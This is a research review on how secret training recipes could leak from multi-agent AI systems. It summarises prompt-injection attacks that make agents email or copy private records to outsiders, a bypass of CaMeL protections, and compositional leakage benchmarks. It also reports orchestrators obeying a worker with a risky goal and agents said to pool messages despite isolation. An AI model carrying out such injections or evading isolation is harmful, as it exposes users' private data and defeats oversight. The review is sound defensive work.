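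Signatures alone would probably not have stopped OMNI-LEAK. They prevent an outsider from forging a message, but the message that misled the orchestrator came from the database agent, which would have signed it. The boundary filters are more relevant because they look for instructions inside what should be data. On their own, they reduced the success rate of attacks that planted text in tool outputs from 43% to 9.5%.

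*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) repeated the OMNI-LEAK setup with a newer model, GPT-5.2. Each agent was protected with CaMeL, a design in which the model that plans the agent's actions never reads the data the agent retrieves. No attack succeeded, but there were only five trials. Without this protection, GPT-4.1 leaked data in about one in 20 runs when the attacker knew the layout, so five runs would pass without a leak roughly three times in four.

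The same researchers then found a way around the protection. A user asks the system to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. An attacker has planted an instruction in the applicant database. The planning models of the database agent and the orchestrator never read this instruction, so their plans stay the same. But the orchestrator's program pastes the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent, which treats the whole message as an instruction from its user. The notification agent then also emails the applicants' details to an outsider.

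Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and retrieved data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with each agent protected individually and 0.0% with the separate channels. The channels made the agents somewhat worse at their ordinary tasks, but the drop in performance was modest for the strongest models.

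Some evidence suggests that orchestrators built on 2026 models still trust their workers too readily. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave one of four workers a risky goal and left the other three loyal to the user. When another worker's evidence contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrator still followed it in 72.0% of cases on average. In one setup, the rate was 48.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.0% for Kimi K3. The harm was often limited, and Kimi K3 had the lowest harm score of the eight models in that setup. The benchmark measures harmful actions in general, so it shows that a bad worker can still influence a current orchestrator but not how often such a worker could use it to steal data.

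### Would it work on a training recipe?

An attacker would have many places to plant text in a laboratory, since workers search the web and read papers. In the twelve-part example, the data worker is the most exposed, because to choose a mix of sources it must read samples of text that strangers wrote.

If the data worker has a private folder, it can leak only its own 3 parts when it follows a planted instruction, but planted text that reaches the orchestrator could in principle expose all 12.

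OMNI-LEAK did not test whether text planted for one worker could make the orchestrator hand over what a different worker had told it. The stolen numbers came from the worker that read the planted text, and the orchestrator only passed them to the worker that could send email. Handing over another worker's information seems a small further step for an orchestrator that already obeys requests in a worker's report, but a model might refuse to take it.

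Records are also easier to steal than a recipe. All the Social Security numbers were in one column, so the database agent could fetch them with a single query. Each has 11 characters, so even the largest theft came to 1,100 characters. A list of settings could be just as short, but an attacker would have to collect it from several workers' reports and would not know whether a number described the final model or a failed trial. An orchestrator could make this easier, since part of its work is sorting the final choices from the failures.

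### Closing the way out

The attacker also needed a way to get the data out. If the notification agent had been able to email only approved addresses, every attack in the table above would have failed at the last step. CaMeL can enforce such a rule, for example by blocking an email that contains private data unless the recipient has permission to read it. Peters-Gill and colleagues left rules like this off in their experiments to study the planning protection on its own.

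Removing email did not keep the data safe. In a variant without the notification agent, Naik and colleagues changed the planted text so that the database agent would copy the private numbers into the public table, where people without permission could read them. Every model leaked data. Claude Sonnet 4, which had resisted all the email attacks, copied the data about once in 10 runs when the attacker knew the layout, and once in 78 to 500 runs otherwise. The researchers suspect that its training taught it to distrust suspicious email addresses, though they did not test this.

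In a laboratory, the equivalent of the public table could be a shared folder, a status page or a report to another team. An agent that can write to any place with looser access controls than its own context can move part of the recipe there, and an insider could then collect it. Preventing such leaks therefore requires controlling where each agent can write as well as whom it can contact. It also requires controlling web access, because search queries and page requests send text to outside servers. A laboratory could let its agents search a stored copy of the web instead, but they would miss recent papers.

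If all these exits were closed, an outsider could no longer use planted text to have the recipe sent out directly. The text could still damage the research. Under attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 100% to about 62% on the two larger databases. Someone allowed to ask limited questions might also piece together a secret from answers that each look harmless.

Closing the exits would not stop the recipe from spreading inside the company either. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested how teams of agents handle private data in 1,000 scenarios and found a leakage rate of 68.8% in the messages between agents. Audits that checked only the final outputs missed 41.7% of the violations. Anything leaked this way enters another agent's context and probably its log, so it could still get out through stolen records or human readers.

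## Rebuilding a secret from partial answers

Even if a laboratory screens every message between agents and lets through only fragments that reveal nothing important on their own, the orchestrator might still work out the secret by combining several of them. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, calls this compositional leakage, a disclosure that emerges only when someone combines two or more responses. Intelligence analysts use an older term, the mosaic effect, for unclassified pieces that add up to classified information.

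The main experiments on this problem use invented personal and business records, so their leakage rates don't carry over to training recipes, but the way the secrets leak probably does.

### An attacker who questions several agents

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) presents 119 scenarios in which no single agent has the sensitive fact. In one, the first agent knows which customer number belongs to which name, the second knows which medical products each customer bought, and the third knows about health conditions from insurance claims. By asking each agent for its piece, an attacker learns that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and infers that he is probably worried about his heart.

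The test set also includes harmless questions that an honest user can answer only by combining several agents' replies. A defense that refused everything would fail these.

The attacker was always Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, while the defending agents ran on one of three models. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of attacks that failed, followed by the percentage of harmless questions answered correctly.

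| What the defending agents do | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step before answering | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Also consult a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| Also consult their record of past questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Also estimate what the questioner already knows | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
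| One agent votes several times; any vote to refuse blocks the answer | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| All agents vote, using a shared record; any vote to refuse blocks the answer | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

With step-by-step reasoning alone, attackers succeeded against Qwen3-32B in 68.9% of cases and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 65.9%. For each model, honest users succeeded at exactly the same rate. These agents apparently did not distinguish harmful combinations from harmless ones, and many of the attacks may have failed only because the attacker got a step wrong.

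Estimating what the questioner already knows stopped most attacks, but it also made the agents refuse honest users more often. Patil and colleagues favor the shared vote as the best balance, but its lead is small and appears only with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-5, a list of sensitive combinations and a record of past questions did about as well. Even in the best configuration, the agents both blocked the harmful question and answered the matching harmless one in only 61.8% of pairs.

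Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a large advantage by supplying a correct plan for each scenario, which described the steps needed to reach the secret. They did this to separate the risk of leakage from the attacker's skill at planning, and they describe the result as approximating an upper bound. An attacker who had to find the plan alone would presumably succeed less often. The bound covers only planning, though, since a stronger model than Qwen3-32B might make fewer mistakes in carrying out the plan.

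An orchestrator is closer to this well-informed attacker than to a stranger, because it wrote the workers' assignments and already knows which worker to ask about what. It would still have to notice which answers together reveal a setting that nobody reported.

The defenses also fit a laboratory poorly. Most of them need a list of the sensitive combinations, and a thief who got such a list for a recipe would know where to look. The shared vote works because every defending agent sees what the questioner asked the others and how they answered. Workers that guarded a recipe this way would have the same weakness as a decentralized team, where every agent reads everyone's findings. They would also be refusing questions from the agent that has to merge their results.

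### Counting the reports that reveal a secret

An orchestrator can put the pieces together without working for an attacker. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that do this while carrying out ordinary requests. In the paper's main example, an employee asks an assistant to process a weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the lunch guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about whether non-compete agreements are valid. It then suggests in a report to the employee's manager that the employee may be looking for another job.

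Qiao and colleagues use *compositional tool depth* to measure how widely such a secret is spread. The depth is the smallest number of tool results that an agent needs to finish the task and that together reveal the secret. It is always at least 2, because they exclude any secret that a single result reveals.

The benchmark has 1,000 tasks with depths from 2 to 5, and each task offers six tools. Every necessary result contains both something the task requires and a fragment of the secret, so a rule that agents may read only what they need would not help. The task never calls for the secret, and a run counts as a leak if the final answer states or clearly implies it.

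A later revision of the paper tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On average they completed 98.0% of the tasks and leaked the secret in 88.6%. Every model leaked it in at least 86% of tasks.

| Results needed to reveal the secret | Tasks completed | Secret leaked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.3% | 78.7% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 90.9% |
| 4 | 97.1% | 91.4% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 93.4% |

Spreading a secret over more results did not protect it here. The agent had to read all of them, and each additional fragment may have given it another clue. A laboratory that spreads a recipe over many reports therefore gains little protection if one orchestrator reads them all.

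Telling the agents to withhold unnecessary details reduced leaks only somewhat. Four of the models leaked in 81.4% of tasks when they reasoned before answering, and the best of three cautionary prompts lowered this to 69.8%. Further training helped Qwen3-32B more, cutting its leakage from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate set of 500 tasks. In 11% of the runs with reasoning, the secret appeared in the model's reasoning text but not in its answer, so a company that checked only the answers would have missed it.

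Even an orchestrator that never disclosed the recipe would solve only part of the problem, because a thief who copied its log could use a different model to combine the fragments.

We can infer little from these rates about how often leaks happen in ordinary use, because every task in the benchmark was built to contain a secret. AI models wrote the tasks and judged the answers. Qiao and colleagues had people review 30% of the benchmark, and the reviewers agreed with the models' judgments of completion and leakage 90.3% of the time.

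### An illustration with a hidden learning rate

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose the orchestrator of the twelve-part project receives one setting from each group, so its held share is 4 of 12. The training-settings worker has reported the batch size but not the learning rate, and the laboratory has blocked the orchestrator from opening that worker's files or asking for the rate. The orchestrator knows only that the rate is one of four candidates, numbered 1 to 4.

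Meanwhile, the architecture worker checks whether a new layer design trains reliably. It runs a small test model with the old and the new layer at each of the four rates and reports the scores. This worker doesn't know which rate the laboratory has chosen, so its table reveals nothing by itself.

| Learning rate | Score with the old layer | Score with the new layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 58 |
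| 2 | 64 | 66 |
| 3 | 64 | 61 |
| 4 | 59 | 61 |

The training-settings worker then runs its chosen rate on the same small model. It reports a score of 64 with the old layer and, a week later, 61 with the new one, without naming the rate. The first score fits rates 2 and 3, and the second fits rates 3 and 4, so the rate must be 3. (Rate 2 looks better with the new layer, but the worker may have chosen rate 3 because it did best on the full-size model.)

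In this example the depth is 3, because the orchestrator needs the table and both scores. Any two of them would leave at least two candidates. Once the orchestrator writes down the learning rate it deduced, the rate is in its context and the orchestrator's held share is 5 of 12, although no worker reported the rate. Neither worker could have predicted this, because neither had the other's results.

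The laboratory could round every score to the nearest ten. Rates 1, 3 and 4 would then all match the reports, and the orchestrator could rule out only rate 2. But it also could not tell a score of 58 from one of 64, and it may need to see differences of that size to choose between designs.

Real scores vary from run to run, and experiments often change several settings at once, so an orchestrator would more often narrow a setting to a range than identify it exactly. Even a range could save a competitor many experiments. Sanitized summaries, which describe a result without the method behind it, have the same problem if they include scores.

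### What a limit on each agent can guarantee

In *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Asif and Amiri (2026) measure leakage by *mutual information*, the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a setting has four equally likely values, identifying it takes 2 bits. A message that always reveals which half of the values contains the setting carries 1 bit about it, and an unrelated message carries none.

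They consider a chain of N agents. Agent number i has its own secret, S_i, and produces an output, O_i, from that secret, the previous agent's output and some public material. The developer limits how much each output can reveal about that agent's own secret:

I(O_i; S_i) ≤ ε_i

An observer then sees the last output, O_N. Asif and Amiri prove the following limit on how much it reveals about all the secrets together:

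I(O_N; S_1, …, S_N) ≤ 2^(N−1) ε_1 + 2^(N−2) ε_2 + … + ε_N

For four agents limited to 1 bit each, the right-hand side is 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 bits. The total can exceed any one agent's limit because each limit covers only what an agent's output reveals about its own secret, not what it passes on from earlier agents. If each of the four agents reveals 1 bit of its own secret and copies forward everything it received, the last output carries 4 bits, and every agent has stayed within its limit.

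Asif and Amiri interpret the doubling as a sign that leakage grows exponentially along a chain. The theorem is only an upper bound, however, and the same assumptions give a much lower one:

1. Divide the information in the last output into what it reveals about the last agent's secret, and what it adds about the earlier secrets for someone who already knows the last one.
2. The first amount is at most ε_N, by that agent's limit.
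3. The last agent learned about the earlier secrets only from the previous output, so the second amount cannot exceed what that output revealed about them.
4. Repeating the argument back to the first agent gives a total of at most ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_N.

Four agents limited to 1 bit each can therefore leak at most 4 bits in total, not 15. In this model, the whole chain can leak at most the sum of the individual agents' limits.

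The experiments do show more leakage in longer chains. With the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA answering medical questions, estimated leakage rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. These figures are averages of what each output reveals about its own agent's secret, so they don't test the theorem, which concerns the total leakage in the last output. The rise was also steady rather than exponential.

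Adding a fourth agent to rewrite the text without private information and a fifth to check the result did not reverse the rise. Training the agents with a penalty for leakage reduced the five-agent figure to 0.14, but the share of harmless questions answered correctly fell from 87% to 81%.

The proof assumes that the secrets are independent, that each agent learns about earlier secrets only through the previous output, and that the observer sees only the final output. An orchestrator with several workers fits these assumptions badly, because the best learning rate depends on the layer design and the orchestrator reads every worker's report. Developers also can't assume that agents are separate, since METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had pooled messages.

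Limits on each agent may guarantee nothing when an observer sees several related outputs. Suppose the secret is the digit 7. One worker reports a random digit, 5, and another reports the last digit of the sum of that number and the secret, which is 2. Whatever the secret is, each report alone is equally likely to be any digit, so it carries no information about the secret. Anyone who has both reports can work out that the sum was 12, the only possible sum ending in 2, and subtract 5 to get 7. Cryptographers split secrets this way so that only people who pool their shares can recover them. Research reports would rarely combine so exactly, but the two scores in the learning-rate example work similarly.

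### What an outsider can learn from searches

Someone outside the company can also piece fragments together. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company ServiceNow, tested how much a research agent's web searches reveal about the private documents of the company using it. The observer could be the search provider or anyone who can read its logs, and does not plant instructions or break into anything.

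The benchmark has 1,001 chains of questions, most of which draw on both private company documents and public web pages. The answer to one question supplies something the agent needs for the next. In one example, the agent twice searches for the growth in a grocery chain's online traffic in 2020. It finds the figure, 15%, in a private document and uses it in a later search on another subject. An observer who sees all three searches can guess that the chain's online traffic grew 15%.

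A second model acts as the observer. It is given every web search in order, but not the documents or the agent's reasoning or answers. Gurung and colleagues count a leak if this model can at least partly answer a question about the private documents, or if it states a private fact without being asked.

| Version of the agent (Qwen3-4B) | Chains solved | Chains that leaked | Web searches per chain |
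|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Trained only to solve the tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Trained to solve them and protect privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

Training for performance alone made the agent search more, which gave the observer more searches to draw on. The privacy training used a small model to estimate how much each batch of searches revealed on its own and how much it added to what earlier batches had revealed, and it penalized the agent for both. The trained agent still searched more than the original, but it named the company in 16.8% of its searches instead of 42.9%. Instructing the original agent to be careful reduced leakage only to 25.5%, mainly because it searched less.

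Gurung and colleagues describe their setup as a stress test that gives something like an upper bound, because the observer sees every search from one task and nothing else. Their trained models were small, and the documents came from only three companies. The measured leak rate also depended on the judge. On a sample of 100 chains, Claude Opus 4.7 found leaks in 14.3% of the privacy-trained agent's chains, while the study's usual judge found them in 7.3%. Both judges ranked the three versions of the agent in the same order.

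A laboratory's workers would run a similar risk when they look up known problems with a particular batch size or layer design. Dividing the recipe among workers limits what any one worker's searches can reveal. But if all the workers use the same search provider, that provider receives fragments from every part of the project, much as the orchestrator does. Removing names from the searches would help. In the ServiceNow tests, the privacy-trained agent leaked in 1.1% of chains when a filter removed every named entity before the search, though it solved fewer chains (52.6%). A filter for a recipe would also have to remove numbers and technical terms, and many searches would be useless without them.

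### Labels that follow the data

Screening each message separately misses what several messages reveal together. *Information-flow control* labels each piece of data and carries the label over to anything an agent makes from it. The system checks these labels before sending text anywhere. CaMeL, the protection that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested against OMNI-LEAK, can apply rules of this kind. Lahjouji and Colaco compared nine types of safeguard and found that only information-flow control covered both compositional leakage and inferences that build up over a session. They describe its use with agents as emerging, and they found no benchmark that tests an agent across databases, tools, memory and messages under a single privacy policy.

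In the learning-rate example, the system could label the architecture worker's table "architecture" and the two scores "training settings." The orchestrator's deduction would carry both labels, so the system could keep the deduction off a status page or out of a report to another team. The orchestrator would still know the learning rate. To prevent that, the laboratory would have to stop any one instance from reading both the table and the scores, and another agent or person would have to check that the learning rate suits the new layer.

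## Google's AI co-mathematician: coordinators on several levels

A laboratory that doesn't want one orchestrator to read every result could put managers between the orchestrator and its workers. Each manager would combine the results of a few workers and send a shorter report upward. Developers already build such trees to divide the work. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, notes that developers can add agents at the lower levels without overwhelming the orchestrator at the top (the *root*), which keeps an overall view.

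A laboratory guarding a recipe would want to take that global view away from the root, but the root uses it to plan. In *ODSA* (2026), a system with no managers, each worker sees only the problem and one instruction. The orchestrator never solves anything itself, but it still has the entire investigation in its context because it decides each step from what the workers have found so far.

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind research system in which several levels of agents help mathematicians explore open problems. The designers separated the levels so that the user would not have to read every agent's working notes. They do not discuss secrecy, so applying their design to a training recipe is an analogy.

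### What each level receives

The user talks to one agent, the project coordinator. Once the user has approved a research question and a list of goals, the project coordinator starts workstreams for the goals, each with its own workstream coordinator. Workstream coordinators can delegate to specialized sub-agents, which search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. Reviewer agents check the results. All the agents run on standard Gemini models.

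| Who | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| User | questions, alerts and each workstream's report; details of any agent's work on request | the problem, source papers, approval of the goals, suggestions |
| Project coordinator | everything the user sends; the workstreams' progress, results and unsolved problems | a goal and instructions for each workstream; a filtered account for the user |
| Workstream coordinator | the research question, its own goal and any instructions the project coordinator chooses to add | tasks for its sub-agents; a written report |
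| Specialized sub-agent | its task and the context its workstream coordinator supplies | a proof, a program or a set of search results |
| Reviewer agent | the report, with tools for checking its references and code | corrections, then approval or rejection |

A workstream coordinator therefore starts with very little information. It learns about the other workstreams only if the project coordinator mentions them or if it looks for itself. This is close to a need-to-know rule, but, as in AOrchestra, the agent that decides what to tell the others must be well informed.

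### Three workstreams on a moving sofa

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the system with the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor. In their example, the user wants an upper limit on the size of a shape that can get around both left-hand and right-hand corners. The project coordinator reads a paper the user uploaded, reports that a mathematician has settled the original problem, and asks which of the open variants to pursue. The coordinator and the user then agree on three goals.

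The first workstream reviews the literature. Its sub-agent finds the papers behind earlier upper limits and extracts the exact statements and proofs.

The second workstream develops the method. Its coordinator designs a computer search, has one sub-agent prove that the search would give a rigorous limit, and has another write the software library and its tests.

The third workstream starts only after the second has finished. Its coordinator imports the library from the shared file system, runs the search on many cloud machines and attaches the results to its report.

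The example also covers the case where the search is too slow. The reviewer keeps rejecting the code, so the workstream coordinator cannot finish. The project coordinator reads the system's record of the failed attempt and asks the user for a better way to rule out hopeless cases early. The user suggests one and asks for more workstreams on other approaches. The example shows how a session might run and does not report a new limit.

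### Where the separation stops

All the agents write to the same file system, and Zheng and colleagues describe no restrictions on which agents can read which files. The third workstream's coordinator could start with only the question and its goal in its context, and still open the library, the literature report and the records of failed attempts. A laboratory's coordinator for post-training would be given 3 of the 12 parts but could read all 12, as with the shared folder in the earlier example.

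The laboratory could give each workstream a private folder instead. The third workstream would still need the library, but could run it as a sealed program without seeing the code. This works until the program fails and someone has to look inside, as happened in the example, where the search was too slow because of how the earlier workstream had designed it. Training research would probably run into this often, since any of the settings behind a disappointing result could have caused it.

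The reports are also designed to reveal a lot. Each one must explain the process that led to the result, with margin notes on where claims came from and links to the agents' internal documents. In the sofa example, one note records that the user suggested the method for ruling out cases. Mathematicians need this detail to check the work. A report on learning rates in the same style would list the rates that failed, explain why they failed, and link to the experiments.

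The reviewers need the detail too, as one of the system's early successes shows. Mathematicians can describe a finite group by a list of rules, and Marc Lackenby used the system to settle an open question about whether every finite group has a description in which dropping any single rule would make the group infinite. The system started one workstream to prove this and another to disprove it. One workstream coordinator first collected descriptions that lacked the property, then switched to proving the claim after a reviewer agent noticed a method that might work. The review process also caught a gap in the draft proof, and Lackenby saw how to fill it after reading the draft and the criticism.

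A reviewer that had received only a score could not have suggested the method, and Lackenby had to read the proof to repair it. The coordinator's change of direction also shows a risk of dividing up a project in advance, because an important result may turn up in a workstream with a different goal.

The project coordinator still has access to more of the project than any other agent. It filters what the user sees by default, decides what information each workstream gets, and needs the results of one workstream before it can start the next. In one benchmark problem, separate workstreams developed the theory and the code, and the project coordinator assembled the answer. In ordinary use, each workstream produces its own report, so the user may combine some of the final results. A laboratory could deliberately give that job to a person.

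The levels of coordinators may have helped the system solve harder problems, but the evidence is weak. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on, scored 19%. The comparison favored the system, which had no limit on model calls and up to 48 hours per problem. Its score was a record when the paper appeared in May 2026, but new models are regularly tested on FrontierMath, so it may have been beaten soon after.

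### The arithmetic of an extra level

Suppose a laboratory gives its 12-part recipe to a root instance, four coordinators (one for each group of settings) and twelve workers (one for each setting). Cursor's coding swarms, in which planners can start sub-planners, have a similar structure. The table gives the number of parts each instance holds.

| Arrangement | Each worker | Each coordinator | Root |
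|---|---|---|---|
| Root and four workers, full reports | 3 of 12 | none | 12 of 12 |
| Root, four coordinators and twelve workers, full reports | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| The same, but coordinators report only scores | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

With full reports, the extra level does not reduce what the root coordinator knows. It mainly limits what the workers know, because each now holds one part of the recipe instead of three. Some workers may still need more than one part, since a worker testing learning rates has to train a model, which requires a layer design and a data mix. The laboratory could have its workers use a standard test model with publicly known settings, but the best learning rate for that model may not suit the real one.

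The extra level also copies every setting into a third context, the coordinator's, in addition to the worker's and the root's. If an attacker has a 1% chance of getting into each instance, independently of the others, the chance that any given setting leaks rises from 2.0% (1 − 0.99²) to 3.0% (1 − 0.99³). The chance that the whole recipe leaks through the root stays at 1%.

The calculation looks better for the laboratory if only the workers are exposed, for example because only they read outside web pages. Each setting is then in one exposed context with or without coordinators, but a successful attack on a worker yields one setting instead of three. This helps only if the planted text stops at the worker. OMNI-LEAK showed that planted text can travel up through a worker's report. An extra coordinator might block it or pass it along in a more innocent-looking form.

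Suppose the laboratory instead lets the coordinators report only scores. The root then holds none of the settings, but it can no longer plan across groups. In the earlier learning-rate example, the new layer design beat the old one 66 to 64 at rate 2 and lost 61 to 64 at rate 3. The architecture coordinator might test at rate 2 and report a gain of two points, while the training-settings coordinator, working with the old layer, chooses rate 3 and reports 64. The root adopts both recommendations and gets 61. It can see that the two don't work together, but it can't tell that changing the rate would solve the problem.

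The root could ask each group for several numbered options and try them in combination without knowing what they are. Five options from each of the four groups would make 5⁴ = 625 training experiments. An agent that could read the options would rule out most of these combinations in advance. Blind trials are practical for a few options on small models, but the compute they need grows quickly with more options or larger models. The scores can also reveal a setting indirectly, as they did in the learning-rate example.

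As a middle option between full reports and bare scores, the root could keep a short status note on each agent and look at one agent's details when needed. *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping* tested an orchestrator of this kind, which correctly answered 90% to 98% of questions from scripted agents, compared with 21% to 60% for one that held every agent's full context. In one scenario, five agents built interdependent parts of a recommendation system, so full context might have helped, but the orchestrator with the notes still scored 94.0% against 56.7%. With real agents, its lead was smaller, at 17 to 20 percentage points.

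This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that such a root could plan a recipe. Each question, such as how to search a graph, concerned one agent's next decision and had an answer fixed in advance. The orchestrator never had to weigh two agents' findings against each other.

The notes also carried information between agents. In the tests with real agents, 40% to 60% of the orchestrator's answers mentioned another agent by its label. The paper describes this as a flaw in the measurement, because the mentions did not make the advice worse. In a laboratory, an agent could learn something it didn't need to know from a comparison with another worker's experiment.

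### Co-Scientist: a supervisor that can work from counts

In Co-Scientist, another Google system, the top agent needs very little of the scientific content. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that propose hypotheses, mainly in biomedicine, then review, rank and improve them. The top agent, called the Supervisor, turns the scientist's goal into a plan and manages a queue of tasks.

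In the published pseudocode, a typical task names an agent, an action and the ID of a hypothesis. When a new hypothesis arrives, the Supervisor queues a review, and when the review is done, it enters the hypothesis in a tournament. From time to time it calculates statistics, such as how many hypotheses are waiting for review and which ways of generating them work best. It uses these to decide where to use computing power, and it doesn't have to read a hypothesis for any of these steps.

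The Supervisor can work this way because the hypotheses compete. A Ranking agent compares them two at a time, usually through a simulated debate for the best ones, and updates their ratings much as chess federations rate players. A laboratory could choose among forty text filters the same way, with a root that saw only the ratings. But a learning rate and a layer design are parts of one model, so ranking them separately doesn't show whether they work together.

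The Meta-review agent does read across the whole project. It gathers all the reviews and debate transcripts from a shared memory and summarizes the most common weaknesses. At the end, it writes the scientist a research overview based on the ten best hypotheses. Like the citation agent in Anthropic's Research feature, it is easy to overlook because another agent is in charge. The shared memory needs protection too, since the other agents also fetch hypotheses from it.

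The system adds the Meta-review agent's summary of what it has learned to every agent's instructions for the next round. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a proposed drug for the nerve disease ALS that may not be able to reach the brain. If only 90% of reviews catch the problem, the summary makes sure that all later reviews check for it. In a laboratory, a similar note saying that training fails above a certain batch size would reach every worker, including those whose tasks didn't involve batch sizes.

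Removing this feedback might do little harm. Gottweis and colleagues measured how well the system's reviews distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The feedback raised the score from 0.521 to 0.597 on a dataset they had built, and from 0.629 to 0.634 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The test did not cover the final overview, which would be harder to do without. A scientist would have to read the separate hypotheses and reviews instead.

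### Splitting a parent agent in two

Another approach limits what an agent remembers. Sidik, Levi and Kimhi (2026), in *Autonomous Topology Mutation*, researchers at Huawei's Toga Networks, propose a system that replaces an overloaded agent with two more specialized ones while the work continues. It has five steps:

1. The system monitors six signs of overload, including tool errors, a growing queue and a mixture of many kinds of work.
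2. If the combined measure stays above a threshold for three checks in a row, a language model divides the agent's tools between two children. The children cannot share a tool or receive one that the parent lacked.
3. The system goes through the parent's memory item by item and gives each item to the child that needs it. Both children can receive an ordinary item, but at most one can receive a secret. The system drops anything neither child needs and logs the reason.
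4. The old and new arrangements work on the next five tasks side by side, and users see only the old one's answers.
5. If the new arrangement succeeds at least as often, and is either faster or exposes fewer secrets, a coordinator takes over the parent's name, address and inbox. The system then shuts the parent down.

The third step is the most useful for a laboratory, but the rule about secrets conflicts with how a recipe works. The architecture child and the training-settings child may both need the learning rate, which is a secret. The paper's description would let only one of them have it, and the algorithm as printed would give it to neither, so at least one child would lack a setting it may need.

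Sidik and colleagues tested the idea in 720 runs with DeepSeek-V3, on tasks they wrote. The tools returned artificial results, so the agents did not search the web or run code. Each cell of the table gives the share of tasks completed, then the average number of secrets exposed per task, based on 60 runs.

| Arrangement | Research | Code repair | Security summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no filter | 90.0% / 0.5 | 3.3% / 1.0 | 96.7% / 2.0 |
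| Two children, tools divided at random | 98.3% / 1.0 | 53.3% / 1.0 | 96.7% / 0 |
| Two children, tools divided by the model | 98.3% / 1.0 | 61.7% / 1.0 | 100% / 0 |
| The same, with the memory divided as well | 98.3% / 0.5 | 48.3% / 0 | 95.0% / 0 |

In the research tasks, splitting the agent without dividing its memory doubled the exposure, because both child agents received the same secrets. Dividing the memory only brought exposure back to the single agent's level. In code repair, dividing the memory removed the exposure, but the success rate fell from 61.7% to 48.3%. That drop could be due to chance, though 60 runs per group are too few to reliably detect a real drop of that size.

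The fall from 2.0 to 0 in the security tasks came from a filter that recognizes patterns such as passwords and bank account numbers. The two-child arrangements all had this filter and the single agent did not, so the figures do not show a benefit from splitting. The filter would also do little to protect a recipe, because a learning rate looks like any other small number, so a laboratory would have to label its own secrets.

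The researchers chose tasks on which one overloaded agent would struggle, so the gains from splitting might be smaller on other tasks. In a small test on real code, with one bug in each of five files, a single agent and a pair of agents each succeeded in all 15 of their trials, but the pair took about twice as long. The method also cannot yet split a child agent that itself becomes overloaded.

This trigger is wrong for secrecy, because an agent that held all 12 parts of a recipe and coped well with the work would never be split. A laboratory would instead have to split agents based on how much of the recipe they hold. Shutting the parent down would leave its logs in place. The new coordinator does not appear to inherit the parent's memory, but if it merges the children's full reports, it will soon hold all 12 parts too.

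If the laboratory stopped the coordinator from reading the reports, each child would hold 6 of the 12 settings and some combinations would go unchecked. The 12 settings make 66 pairs, 12 within groups and 54 between groups. A child that covers two groups can check the 9 pairs between them, so two children can check 18 of the 54. Most of the remaining 36 may not matter, but the laboratory can't be sure which ones do until someone checks them.

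The laboratory could cover all 54 pairs with six agents, one for each pair of groups, so that no agent held more than 6 of the 12 parts. However, an intruder could get the whole recipe from two of them, such as the agent for data and architecture and the agent for training settings and post-training. The agents would also make conflicting proposals. One might propose a lower learning rate to suit the new layer while another proposed a higher one to suit the reinforcement-learning tasks, and whoever chose between them would need to know about architecture, training settings and post-training.

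## Cursor's agent swarms: planners that are replaced

If some agent has to combine the results, a laboratory could at least limit how long any one instance does so. It would regularly replace this integrator with a new instance that works from a *handover*, the notes and files its predecessor left behind. In 2026, Cursor, the code-editor company, described agent teams with regular fresh starts. Its aim was to keep the agents from drifting off task, not to limit what they knew, and most of the work was ordinary software. Cursor's reports can show whether one agent can continue another's work, but the effect on secrecy has to be calculated separately.

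### From equal agents to planners

At first, all of Cursor's agents had the same status and coordinated through one shared file, according to Wilson Lin in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026). Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file, and a lock stopped two agents from claiming the same task. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor then removed the lock and rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. That was more robust, but the agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project.

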